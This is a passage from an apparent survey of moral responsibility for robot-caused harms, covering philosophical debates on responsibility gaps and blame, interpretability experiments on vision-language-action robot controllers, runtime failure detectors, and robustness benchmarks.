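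For some products, a single failure cannot show whether the product is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller use the malaria drug Mefloquine as an example. Suppose that no more than 1 patient in 1,000 ought to suffer hallucinations. If one patient hallucinates, we still need figures for many patients to tell whether the drug meets that standard. Household robots raise the same problem. If robots cause harmful surprises at a permitted rate of one in 1,000 instructions, about 6% of homes will still see two or more in their first 400 instructions. A family whose robot has broken two vases can't tell whether the robot is unreliable or they were unlucky, but the maker or a regulator can tell from the records of thousands of homes.

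Simpson and Müller therefore argue that public authorities must set the standard and license products, engineers must meet the standard, and users must stay within the published limits. If all do so, nobody is to blame for the remaining failures, because nobody is blameworthy for failing to do more than morality requires. The drug company may still owe Andy compensation. By the same reasoning, an operator who uses an approved robot as directed would not deserve blame for a rare accident, even if she knew the exact failure rate.

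However, the people at risk may not be the people who benefit. Simpson and Müller imagine a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads own cars. The Rats, Badgers and Moles never agreed to the danger and don't benefit from the cars, so someone, usually a Toad, is to blame whenever a car runs one of them over. An army with robots would likewise protect its own soldiers by exposing enemy civilians to a new danger, so by the same reasoning no failure would be tolerable.

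To answer this, they compare policies for protecting 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 are expected to die. The first two policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
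| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F saves more lives than E, but only by making a million people less safe than before. G is unequal too, yet everyone gains from it. H would be fairer than G if it were available. Simpson and Müller think that military robots could resemble G, because they compare the risk to enemy civilians with the risk in a war fought entirely by human soldiers, not with the risk in peacetime. Their first condition is that the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and their second is that this risk be as low as technologically feasible. They found scientists divided on the empirical question of whether any robot meets the first condition.

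### Blameless harms and control gaps

Simpson and Müller accept that there can be a gap in blame, but Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless, like an ordinary accident, or the fault of designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

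Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set out their reasoning more fully in a later paper, *Artificial agents* (2024). They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed, and they argue that this definition contradicts itself. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible, so it must be possible to blame someone. They suggest two causes for the common belief in gaps. People infer too quickly from a terrible outcome that somebody must deserve blame, and they overlook those who are indirectly to blame, such as a safety officer who left out a protective measure long before the accident.

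They also reject Sparrow's comparison with a human pilot. They argue that a machine without moral agency is more like a small child, and that nobody finds it strange when a small child is not blamed.

The argument from the definition shows only that blame cannot be both fitting and impossible. If a robot scalds a child and nobody is at fault, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the event an accident and Matthias would call it a gap, but they all agree that there is nobody to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make a more useful proposal about what should have happened beforehand. They say a machine has a "control gap" if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control that it should have or imitate, which in practice means that it exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. In their example, a drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver who has an accident because the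 sun is in her eyes does not, however terrible the result.

The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive some flaws as part of being human. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, have a duty to close control gaps. They can do this through safety engineering, social control or meaningful human control, among other means.

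The user is missing from this list because a fully autonomous machine, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define it, has no operator. That definition suits a driverless taxi, whose passenger only names a destination, better than it suits a household robot. They describe machines that cannot set their own goals as semi-autonomous and dependent on human operators, and a robot that waits for somebody to say "put the soup in the basket" fits that description. Indirect blame can then also apply to its user. A father who sends a clumsy robot past his toddler could have prevented the accident at an earlier point, as the drunk driver could have.

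Veluwenkamp later modified the position in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, which keeps the term "epistemic responsibility gap" for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and uses "control misalignment" for cases where control is badly distributed. The first concept makes the opacity of learned controllers relevant, which it was not in the earlier argument. If a robot scalds someone, the cause may be poor training data, a careless test or a reckless instruction. Someone may be at fault, but investigators may be unable to find out who.

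### Owing an answer without deserving blame

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that machines make too many people responsible, not too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. He calls this "strict moral answerability".

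Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child in an accident he could not have foreseen. If the driver shrugged it off, he would insult the child's parents and add to the harm. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. The account can be short, and sometimes an acknowledgement or an apology is enough. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner: when we fail to do what we had reason to do, the reason remains, and we should do the next best thing. For example, a parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow.

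When a machine causes harm, several people may be in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Both Carol and Dan must answer for it, as must anyone else who contributed, such as testers and regulators. Sharing the responsibility doesn't excuse any of them, although the obligation to answer may be stronger for some than for others.

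Kiener admits that it is impractical to demand answers from everybody and arbitrary to pick out a few people. He suggests that people can help by volunteering to answer. An owner who steps forward after an accident gives the victim permission to turn to her first, so nobody has singled her out unfairly.

A defender of the responsibility gap will say that Kiener addresses a different question, since Matthias and Sparrow were asking whom we can justly blame or punish. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for the harm their machines do, it is unclear why anyone would need blame as well, unless the answers reveal a fault. This reply is more convincing for a broken vase or a lost passport than for Sparrow's war crime, where it seems too optimistic because the relatives of the dead may want more than an explanation.

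Kasar (2025) also holds that the operator can owe a response without being a wrongdoer. On this view, the harm is an unintentional action of the user or designer, who therefore owes an explanation, an apology or repair, much as most people apologise for accidentally treading on a stranger's foot. But some consequences are too remote to count as a person's action. Porter discusses a version of Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a worker who pumps poisoned water into a house. If the worker has no idea that the water is poisoned, she is responsible for the pumping but not clearly for the poisoning. Kasar's view is therefore easiest to accept when the robot botches what the operator asked for, as when a robot told to clear the table throws away a passport. If the same robot went into the next room and pulled down a bookcase, it would be odd to say that the operator had unintentionally pulled it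 down.

Trystan Goetze's 2022 account of vicarious responsibility avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require the harm to be the person's own action. Parents apologise and pay when their child breaks a neighbour's window, even if they supervised the child properly. Goetze argues that computing professionals should likewise take responsibility for the systems they design, although they may not be to blame for the harm. Extending this argument from designers to operators takes a further step. An owner who has lived with a robot for years and profits from its work has a tie to it that resembles the designer's, but a guest who once asked it for a cup of tea hardly has such a tie. On Kiener's account, even the guest must answer for the harm, at least by saying what she asked for and apologising.

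### Gaps worth having

John Danaher has written on both sides of the question. Oimann and Tollon recount that he warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people strongly desire to punish somebody for a harm caused by a robot but may find no appropriate target. Steven Kraaijeveld replied that this desire is a poor guide to who deserves blame, so leaving it unsatisfied is not necessarily unjust.

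In 2022 Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are worth having. Some choices are tragic, in the sense that every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one free bed and two dying patients will have to live with the decision, whichever patient she picks. If a machine chose, nobody would have to bear that burden.

However, somebody still decides to let the machine choose, and that person may have worse motives than sparing a doctor's conscience. Porter warns of "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to hide their own responsibility for a bad outcome. A hospital, for example, could install the machine to protect itself from angry families. The argument also has little bearing on most instructions to robots, because a task like clearing a table involves no tragic choice to feel guilty about.

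### Being responsible and holding someone responsible

Some of these philosophers disagree about robots, and others about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon trace the second dispute to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Before Strawson, philosophers usually assumed that facts about a person, such as whether she could have acted otherwise, determine whether it is right to hold her responsible. Strawson argued instead that our practices of resenting, forgiving and holding one another responsible determine what it is to be responsible.

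Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors into two camps by the language they use. The first camp bases responsibility on capacities such as control or autonomy, and the second bases it on changing social practices. In the first camp, Sparrow and Heather Roff believe there is a responsibility gap, while Danaher (in his 2016 paper), Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich do not. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, in the second camp, also deny the gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody in the second camp who believes in it. Seven authors are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a practice that people can adapt to new machines is less likely to leave nobody to hold responsible.

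By the same test, Calderonio, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks belong in the first camp, since their arguments depend on who had control. They could in principle resolve their disagreement with Matthias by agreeing on how much control and foresight blame requires. Kiener is harder to place because he begins with causes and obligations but defends his view by describing how people should treat one another after an accident.

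The difference also affects what counts as evidence. If most people blamed the operator of a robot that had malfunctioned unforeseeably, a philosopher in the first camp could say that they were wrong, just as they would be wrong to blame a toddler. A philosopher in the second camp cannot dismiss the finding so easily, but need not let majority opinion decide who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon explain that the second camp usually also requires the reaction to be fitting, meaning that there is the right sort of reason for it.

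### When someone may give the instruction

The father who wants his robot to carry hot soup past a toddler needs to know beforehand whether he may send it. The reply from knowing risk-taking and the start-button argument both imply that he will be responsible if he knows the odds and goes ahead, but they provide no standard for judging which odds are acceptable.

Applied to the home, Simpson and Müller's conditions require the robot to put the child at less risk than whoever would otherwise carry the soup, and at as little risk as is feasible. If the robot drops one load in fifty and the father drops one in five hundred, he should carry it himself. If the robot is steadier, he may send it, but he must first put the toddler in a playpen if he can. A task that nobody would otherwise perform, such as having the robot juggle knives for guests, fails because there would be no risk without the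 robot.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mainly require that the robot have no control gap in the setting where the father uses it. Makers and regulators must ensure this, so he may rely on their approval if it covers hot liquids near children. Kiener expects users of self-driving cars to stay within the prescribed limits and remain alert enough to take over. For the father, this means watching the robot and being close enough to stop it. If he meets these obligations, he is protected from blame but still has to answer for any harm. Kasar and Goetze add no test of acceptable risk, but their views imply that nobody should start a robot without being prepared to explain, apologise or repair if it does harm. Danaher's argument would help the father only if every way of serving the soup wronged somebody.

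Porter is the strictest. She thinks an operator escapes blame for an unforeseen harm only if three things are true of the decision to use the machine:

- The operator was not negligent.
- The assessment of the risk took account of moral values, such as whether the people exposed to it also benefit and whether they could avoid it.
- The purpose was good enough to justify imposing the risk.

In her example, a self-driving car injures a child while taking a woman called Jacinta to the supermarket. The car and the road are both approved, and regulators have done most of the thinking about risk for Jacinta. She may be blameless if she took the car to reduce pollution or because it was safer, but she is partly to blame for the injury if the journey was just "a vanity trip in a shiny new toy".

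Porter considers the objection that such a standard would paralyse people, since almost everything we do imposes some small risk on others. She replies that the harms are serious even if they are unlikely, and that many machines of the same type may expose many people to them. But the same is true of ordinary cars, and few people think a careful driver is to blame for an unavoidable accident because she was only out for fun. Porter also argues that the risk is of a special kind, because the machine may act in surprising ways and its user cannot directly control it. That is a reason to treat Jacinta more strictly than an ordinary driver, although it is a weaker one if the machine has a long record of being safer than people.

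Porter's standard can therefore lead to a different verdict from Simpson and Müller's on the same instruction. Suppose the robot spills soup less often than the father does, and he has taken every feasible precaution. If he sends the robot because it is safer, he satisfies both standards. If he sends it only to impress his guests and the robot scalds the child in a way nobody foresaw, he still meets Simpson and Müller's conditions, but Porter would blame him.

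## Experiments that look inside robot controllers

Researchers can record every number a robot controller's network computes while it works, change some of those numbers, and run the same task again, which nobody can do with a human assistant. Some of these experiments test whether the words of an instruction affect the robot's movement at all. Others look for signs inside the network that an attempt is about to fail. If such signs were reliable and came early enough, operators could foresee failures they cannot foresee now, and Matthias's argument would be much weaker.

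### Tools for looking inside

For each new image, the network computes new intermediate results called activations. These are long lists of numbers that pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them.

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. To test whether a layer registers which of two cans the operator named, a researcher records the layer's activations $h$ in many runs and labels each recording "soup" or "tomato sauce". She then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make $w \cdot h + b$ positive for soup and negative for tomato sauce. If the same values sort new recordings correctly, the layer contains the information, though the network may not use it.

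A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into simpler parts. A single number in the list usually plays a part in many unrelated computations, so researchers train a second, small network to rewrite the list in terms of a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang use four or eight times as many features as there are numbers in the list, and keep only the 64 most active:

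$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_{64}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^{\top} z + b$$

The matrix $W$ turns the activations into features $z$, and its transpose turns the features back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the original activations $h$. Researchers then look at when each feature is active, for example only while the gripper is holding something. To check whether the features leave out anything important, they replace $h$ with $\hat h$ and let the robot continue. With π0.5, the success rate fell from 90% to 81% when the autoencoder handled each of the 50 actions in a chunk separately. When it handled only their average, the rate fell to 3%. The reconstruction was still more than 95% accurate by the usual statistical measure, so a reconstruction can score well and still leave out information the robot needs.

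Steering means changing chosen activations during a run. If turning up a feature makes the arm slow down, that feature helps to control speed.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another:

1. The researcher records the activations at a chosen layer during run A.
2. She starts run B with a different scene or instruction.
3. At every step, she overwrites B's activations at that layer with A's.
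4. The rest of the network computes a movement, which she compares with the movements in both original runs.

If run B now resembles run A, the copied activations carry whatever made the runs differ. Steering and patching can therefore show what causes a movement, while a probe can only show what information is present.

### Steering speed and height

The layers of a VLA contain thousands of units called neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, and researchers can translate this list into the words it makes more likely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) picked out groups of neurons whose words shared a theme, such as "slow" or "up". They then held each group at a fixed value while the controller ran, regardless of what the cameras showed.

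They first tried this in simulation with OpenVLA, a publicly available model with 7 billion parameters. Over ten long tasks, the gripper moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons switched on than with the "slow" ones.

For a test on a real arm, the researchers further trained π0-FAST, a variant of π0, on their own demonstrations of the arm carrying a toy penguin at various heights and a toy seal at various speeds, without labels for height or speed. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements, over ten runs each. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the robot's normal movement was already high and fast by the model's standards. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified movements, while the researchers calculated what the steered controller would have done at each step. The test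 therefore did not show whether a robot slowed in this way would still deliver the seal.

Adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction had less effect than switching on the neurons. Most operators can control a robot only through instructions, so a father who tells his robot to carry the soup slowly may reduce the risk less than he thinks. A maker could use such neurons to build a speed setting. But Häon and colleagues warn that a single group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

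### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues begin with a VLA that has been trained to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket and does so on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the VLA put the soup on the floor. The controller may look for the basket but reach inaccurately, or it may repeat a movement towards where the basket stood in training. It is hard to tell which from normal runs, because the basket was always in the same place in the training data.

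They therefore used activation patching. Their study covers five VLAs and more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated. With π0.5, they recorded activations from the last two layers of the action module during one task and copied them into runs with a different scene and instruction. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 runs, but completed the task it had been given in only 2.6%.

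| Model | Runs | Followed the recorded task, near-ties excluded | Near-ties included | Completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

A near-tie is a movement that resembles both tasks almost equally. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the figures with near-ties come from somewhat fewer runs and use a different measure, gripper velocity. By that measure, GR00T hardly ever followed the recorded task. The effect is therefore robust for π0.5 and fairly robust for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that produces movements differently, but not for VLAs in general.

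SmolVLA's 52.1% is an average of two experiments. Copying into the action module redirected the arm in 78.6% of runs, and copying into the backbone did so in 25.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its backbone and action module alternate. However, they also overwrote less of this model, replacing only what one part of each layer adds to the activations, so information about the real scene could still get through. The sixth controller, ACT, takes no instructions and served as a control, but copying had no effect on its output, so it provides no evidence either way.

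The 99.6% is also less surprising than it sounds. After the last two layers of the action module, nothing in the network looks at the scene again. Flow matching turns noise $x_0$ into a movement $x_1$. If the copied activations fix the direction of this change as $x_1 - x_0$, a new run that starts from different noise $x_0'$ must end at

$$x_0' + (x_1 - x_0) = x_1 + (x_0' - x_0)$$

With copied activations, a new run produces the recorded movement plus the difference between the new starting noise and the original noise. For example, if a number went from 0.8 to 0.2 in the recorded run and starts at 0.5 in the new run, it ends at −0.1. Grant and colleagues give the same formula. When they also reused the original noise in simulation, the copied activations reproduced the recorded movement exactly.

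The experiment thus shows that the last layers contain a finished movement, not a general idea of the task that the robot could still adapt to a new scene. It provides less evidence about how the earlier layers produce that movement in normal use. The content of the activations matters, since random activations of the same size sent the arm towards the recorded task no more often than chance. The recorded activations did not have to replace the live ones completely. An equal blend of the two redirected 34 of 35 runs, while a blend with one quarter recorded activations redirected only 4.

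Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a real UR10e arm, after training π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. When they copied activations from a block-stacking task into runs where the arm was told to put a plush toy in a bowl, it stacked blocks in all 26 runs. When they copied activations from the toy task into block-stacking runs, the arm carried out the toy task in 18 of 26 runs and reached for the toy but failed to grasp it in the rest. In 49 runs without copied activations, the arm never performed the wrong task.

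They then moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had stood during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, then closed and reopened its gripper there. If another block was there, the arm picked that up instead. Without the copied activations, the same controller reached for the object in its new place. The test therefore confirms that the recording is tied to fixed positions, as one would expect, but it doesn't show that the controller ignores object positions in normal operation.

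Undisturbed runs provide better evidence of that. VLAs do much worse on benchmarks that shift objects by a few centimetres. On one long task, π0.5 failed all 25 attempts in one batch of starting layouts but succeeded in 23 and 20 of the 25 attempts in the two neighbouring batches. An owner who has watched her robot clear the table a hundred times, always with the table in the same place, may know little about what it will do after she rearranges the furniture.

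### Robots that work without an instruction

If the scene largely determines the movement, the operator's words may matter less than she thinks. Grant and colleagues tested this by giving the controllers an empty instruction on two groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. In the Object group, the scene usually makes the task clear, while in the Goal group the same scene allows several tasks.

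| Model | Object group: correct instruction | Object group: no instruction | Goal group: correct instruction | Goal group: no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | – | – |

OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of the Object tasks without any instruction. To command something normally means to bring it about by asking for it. A person who told this robot to put the soup in the basket would have changed very little by speaking, because the robot would almost always have done it anyway. She would have contributed mainly by switching it on in front of that scene, so Calderonio's start button describes her role better than Porter's delegation does. In the Goal group, however, success collapsed without the instruction, so the operator's words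 did select the task.

The models also differ greatly. SmolVLA never succeeded on the Object tasks without an instruction, but on the easy tasks of another benchmark, MetaWorld, it succeeded in 82% of runs without one and 85% with one. An operator can't assume that one robot uses language the way another does.

The worst results came from prohibitions. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of the instruction, π0.5 completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 runs. Thirty runs is a small sample, but the result is too lopsided to be chance. If a household robot behaved like this, an owner who told it "do not throw away the passport" might make it more likely to do so than if she had never mentioned the passport. She would have a good excuse the first time, because anyone would expect a machine that accepts sentences to handle the word "not". A maker who knew about the problem and did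 not warn her would not have that excuse.

The instruction does reach the network, since a linear probe on the late layers of each model could identify the type of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues also found where the instruction takes effect. When they replaced it with meaningless filler words, the robot completed the intended task in only 12 of 150 runs. When they added a single direction, calculated from runs with the real instruction, to the activations in an early layer of the backbone, the robot completed the task in 113 runs, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size. These results suggest that the backbone selects the goal and the action module supplies the path to it.

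All these controllers had received further training on the benchmark's own tasks, with much the same layouts each time. Such training may teach a network to identify the task from the picture. A controller trained in a hundred homes, where the same kitchen table calls for different chores on different days, would probably depend more on the words of the instruction. Grant and colleagues predict that more varied training would make the copied movements less dominant, but they did not test this. They also describe their altered instructions as very basic.

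### Which words affect the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions more gradually. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks and altered the accompanying instruction in five ways:

- They replaced a word with a synonym.
- They replaced it with a more general term, such as "fruit" for "apple".
- They reversed a direction, so that "left" became "right".
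- They replaced an object with one that was not in the scene.
- They deleted the instruction.

For each altered instruction, the researchers copied activations from the run with the original wording into the altered run, one layer at a time. They measured how much this changed the difference between the predicted movement and the robot's movement in the demonstration. A large change means that the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

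Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer version of Nvidia's model, reacted strongly to reversed directions and to an empty instruction, but weakly to absent objects. In GR00T, naming an object that wasn't there had almost the same effect as using a synonym for one that was. If an operator mistakenly asks for salt when there is only sugar on the table, a human helper would tell her. A controller that barely reacts to the difference might bring the sugar, although Wulff and Cangelosi did not test this on a robot.

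They did most of the analysis with a shortcut called attribution patching, because exact patching needs a separate computation for every layer and position. The shortcut estimates the effect of restoring the original activations from the slope of the error $M$ at the altered ones:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}})^{\top} \nabla M$$

This is like estimating the height of a distant hilltop from the steepness of the ground underfoot, which works only if the slope is even. Wulff and Cangelosi checked the estimates against exact patching in selected layers. The two agreed closely for GR00T, with a correlation of 0.95, but hardly at all for π0.5, where the correlation was 0.09 and the shortcut gave effects of the opposite sign for reversed directions. Exact patching still found large effects of direction words in π0.5, but a detailed map of its layers based on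 the shortcut would be unreliable. Anyone using these methods to explain an accident would first need to check that they work on the model involved.

Even exact patching can show only that words influence the movement, not that the network interprets them correctly. Suppose the robot in the demonstration puts a mug on the left plate, and the altered instruction replaces "left" with "right". A controller that put the mug on the plate on the right would depart from the demonstration, but so would one that waved its arm about, and both would score as sensitive to the word "right".

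### Warnings while the robot is working

Detecting signs of failure inside a controller might let someone stop the robot in time. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, found that when a vision-language-action (VLA) model was failing at different tasks in simulation, its activations were often similar across those tasks. They trained a small network on activations from successful and failed runs to produce a failure score that rises as a run goes wrong. The network adds less than a millisecond to each step.

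Gu and colleagues tested the detector on tasks it had not seen in training. Its accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. In simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged 78% on new tasks, compared with 74% for the best rival method. On a real arm, where three of the 13 tasks were new to the detector, no method did better than 64%. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

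SAFE sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Gu and colleagues ran the detector on successful runs of familiar tasks and chose a threshold that a set share of them, such as 90%, never reached. At 90%, no more than 10% of future successful runs should cause a false alarm, provided they are of the same kind. New tasks can violate this condition, and in three of the five sets of experiments, false alarms exceeded the expected limit. The guarantee is therefore weakest on unfamiliar tasks, when the operator of a general-purpose robot most needs a warning.

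Warnings can also come too late. In the failed runs on the real arm that Gu and colleagues illustrate, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured timing more strictly. They saved the state of a simulation at intervals during each run of OpenVLA and restarted it several times from each saved state. They considered the run past the point of no return once the controller could recover in no more than about a tenth of the restarts. A warning was useful only if it came before that point.

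| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failed runs with a warning in time | Typical lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

OpenVLA failed at about half of these tasks. False alarms would be a much bigger nuisance with a more reliable robot, such as the father's, which drops one load in fifty. If the middle threshold performed equally well in his kitchen, he would get a timely warning of 11 of the 20 drops in 1,000 errands. He would also get 245 false alarms among the 980 successful errands, so only about one alarm in 23 would be genuine. He would soon learn to ignore them, like the bank staff in Douer and Meyer's example, and it would be harsh to blame him for ignoring the one that mattered.

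Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved on earlier detectors in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They trained theirs on the activations that come before a failure, reasoning that later ones only teach a detector what a failed run looks like, and set its threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40–86% of their tests, compared with 0–21% for earlier detectors. The detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, which would help an operator decide what to do. Some monitors judge the robot only by its movements, and *VLA-Scope* (2026) combines this with evidence from inside the network.

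None of these detectors provides the single-run forecast that Matthias demands, because the warning comes after the operator has given the instruction. It helps her more in controlling the robot than in deciding whether to start it. A reliable alarm makes her more responsible for what happens next if she is in the room and can press a stop button, but it makes no difference if she has gone to work, unless the robot stops by itself. SAFE and the detector by Rogers and colleagues also learn to predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will cause harm along the way, so a run in which the robot delivers the soup but knocks over a vase would count as a success.

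### Explaining a failure afterwards

Interpretability is more useful after an accident, when there is time to study recordings. Grant and colleagues propose three rules for diagnosing a failure. If the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the action module. If it never commits to a movement, the fault is probably in the backbone. If it fails in one group of layouts but succeeds in similar ones, the problem is probably its sensitivity to where objects stand, rather than a flaw in the whole model. The first two rules apply only to models with a separate action module and backbone, such as π0.5. They are also based largely on faults that the researchers induced, so an investigator who relied on them after a real accident would be going beyond the evidence.

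Rogers and colleagues tried to produce explanations in words. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature in OpenVLA that was strongly active when the robot stood almost still beside an object. Of the 30 runs in which this feature was most active, 29 failed. They then had another AI model describe video clips from the moments when such features became active, for instance that the gripper was hovering near the handle of a moka pot without moving it. They tested how well the descriptions could be used to pick out new clips in which the feature was active. The descriptions averaged 76% on a scale where guessing gives 50%, and mismatched descriptions scored 58%. One of the published examples scored 42%. Even a good description covers what the robot was doing when things went wrong, which a witness could often have reported too, and Rogers and colleagues present the descriptions only as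 candidates for a causal explanation.

Explanations like these could narrow the moral accountability gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. A hospital might be able to tell a patient that the robot took away his tray because it repeated a movement from its training regardless of the instruction. But someone must have recorded the activations, or enough of the camera images and starting noise to recompute them, and must have access to the network's parameters. A nurse or household user normally has neither the records nor the parameters, and with a closed model only the maker has both. The operator can still say what she asked for, what she knew about the robot and why she thought the task was safe. Kiener's answerability requires little more of her, but the maker would have to explain what happened inside the network.

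## Forecasting a robot's failures by testing it from outside

Testers can forecast how often a robot will fail by running it many times and counting the failures, without understanding its neural network. The forecast holds only for conditions like those of the tests. Since 2025, researchers have measured how far success rates fall when they rearrange the scene or change the instruction. Others generate the test runs on a computer, watch for signs of trouble during a run, or limit what the robot's motors can do.

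### Changing one thing at a time

The LIBERO benchmark tests controllers on the same tasks they were trained on, with the objects moved by barely visible amounts. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspected that a controller could score above 90% on such a test by repeating memorised movements. They changed the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings, and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 runs per task. Changing the positions or the task reduced success rates to zero or nearly zero, though the best result after a position change was 38%, by π0.5 on one group of tasks where the other two controllers scored 0%.

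When the researchers put alphabet soup where the salad dressing usually stood, a robot told to fetch the dressing picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on air. The robot made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". It could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction. Anyone who has read these results can foresee that such a robot will reach for the place where an object used to be.

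*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten controllers, varying seven conditions one at a time. The table gives the success rates of four of the controllers.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Camera position or angle | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
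| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| Background textures | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% |

A controller's score under normal conditions is a poor guide to its scores under changed ones. π0 beats π0-FAST by almost nine points when nothing changes, but after a change of camera π0 succeeds in 16% of runs and π0-FAST in 66%. Experience with people doesn't help much either. A person can pick up a can whether their arm starts raised or lowered, but changing the arm's starting position hurt three of these four controllers more than any other change. The fairly good scores for reworded instructions are partly misleading, because the instructions had little effect on what some controllers did. When Fei and colleagues asked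 for the tomato sauce instead of the soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the soup.

Newer controllers do much better on these tests. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus for a model with only 2.4 billion parameters. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, about two points more than π0.5. The controller in *Leap-VLA* (2026) averages 69.2%, falling from 80.4% under the mildest changes to 53.3% under the strongest. Most controllers still do considerably worse than on undisturbed tasks. The success rate drops from 97% to 80% for the controller in *RoboSeed* (2026), and from 99.0% to 82.5% for the one in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026). A buyer who relied on the undisturbed score for the *MachEmbodied-U0* controller would expect it to fail 1% of the time, but it fails 17.5% of the time when conditions change.

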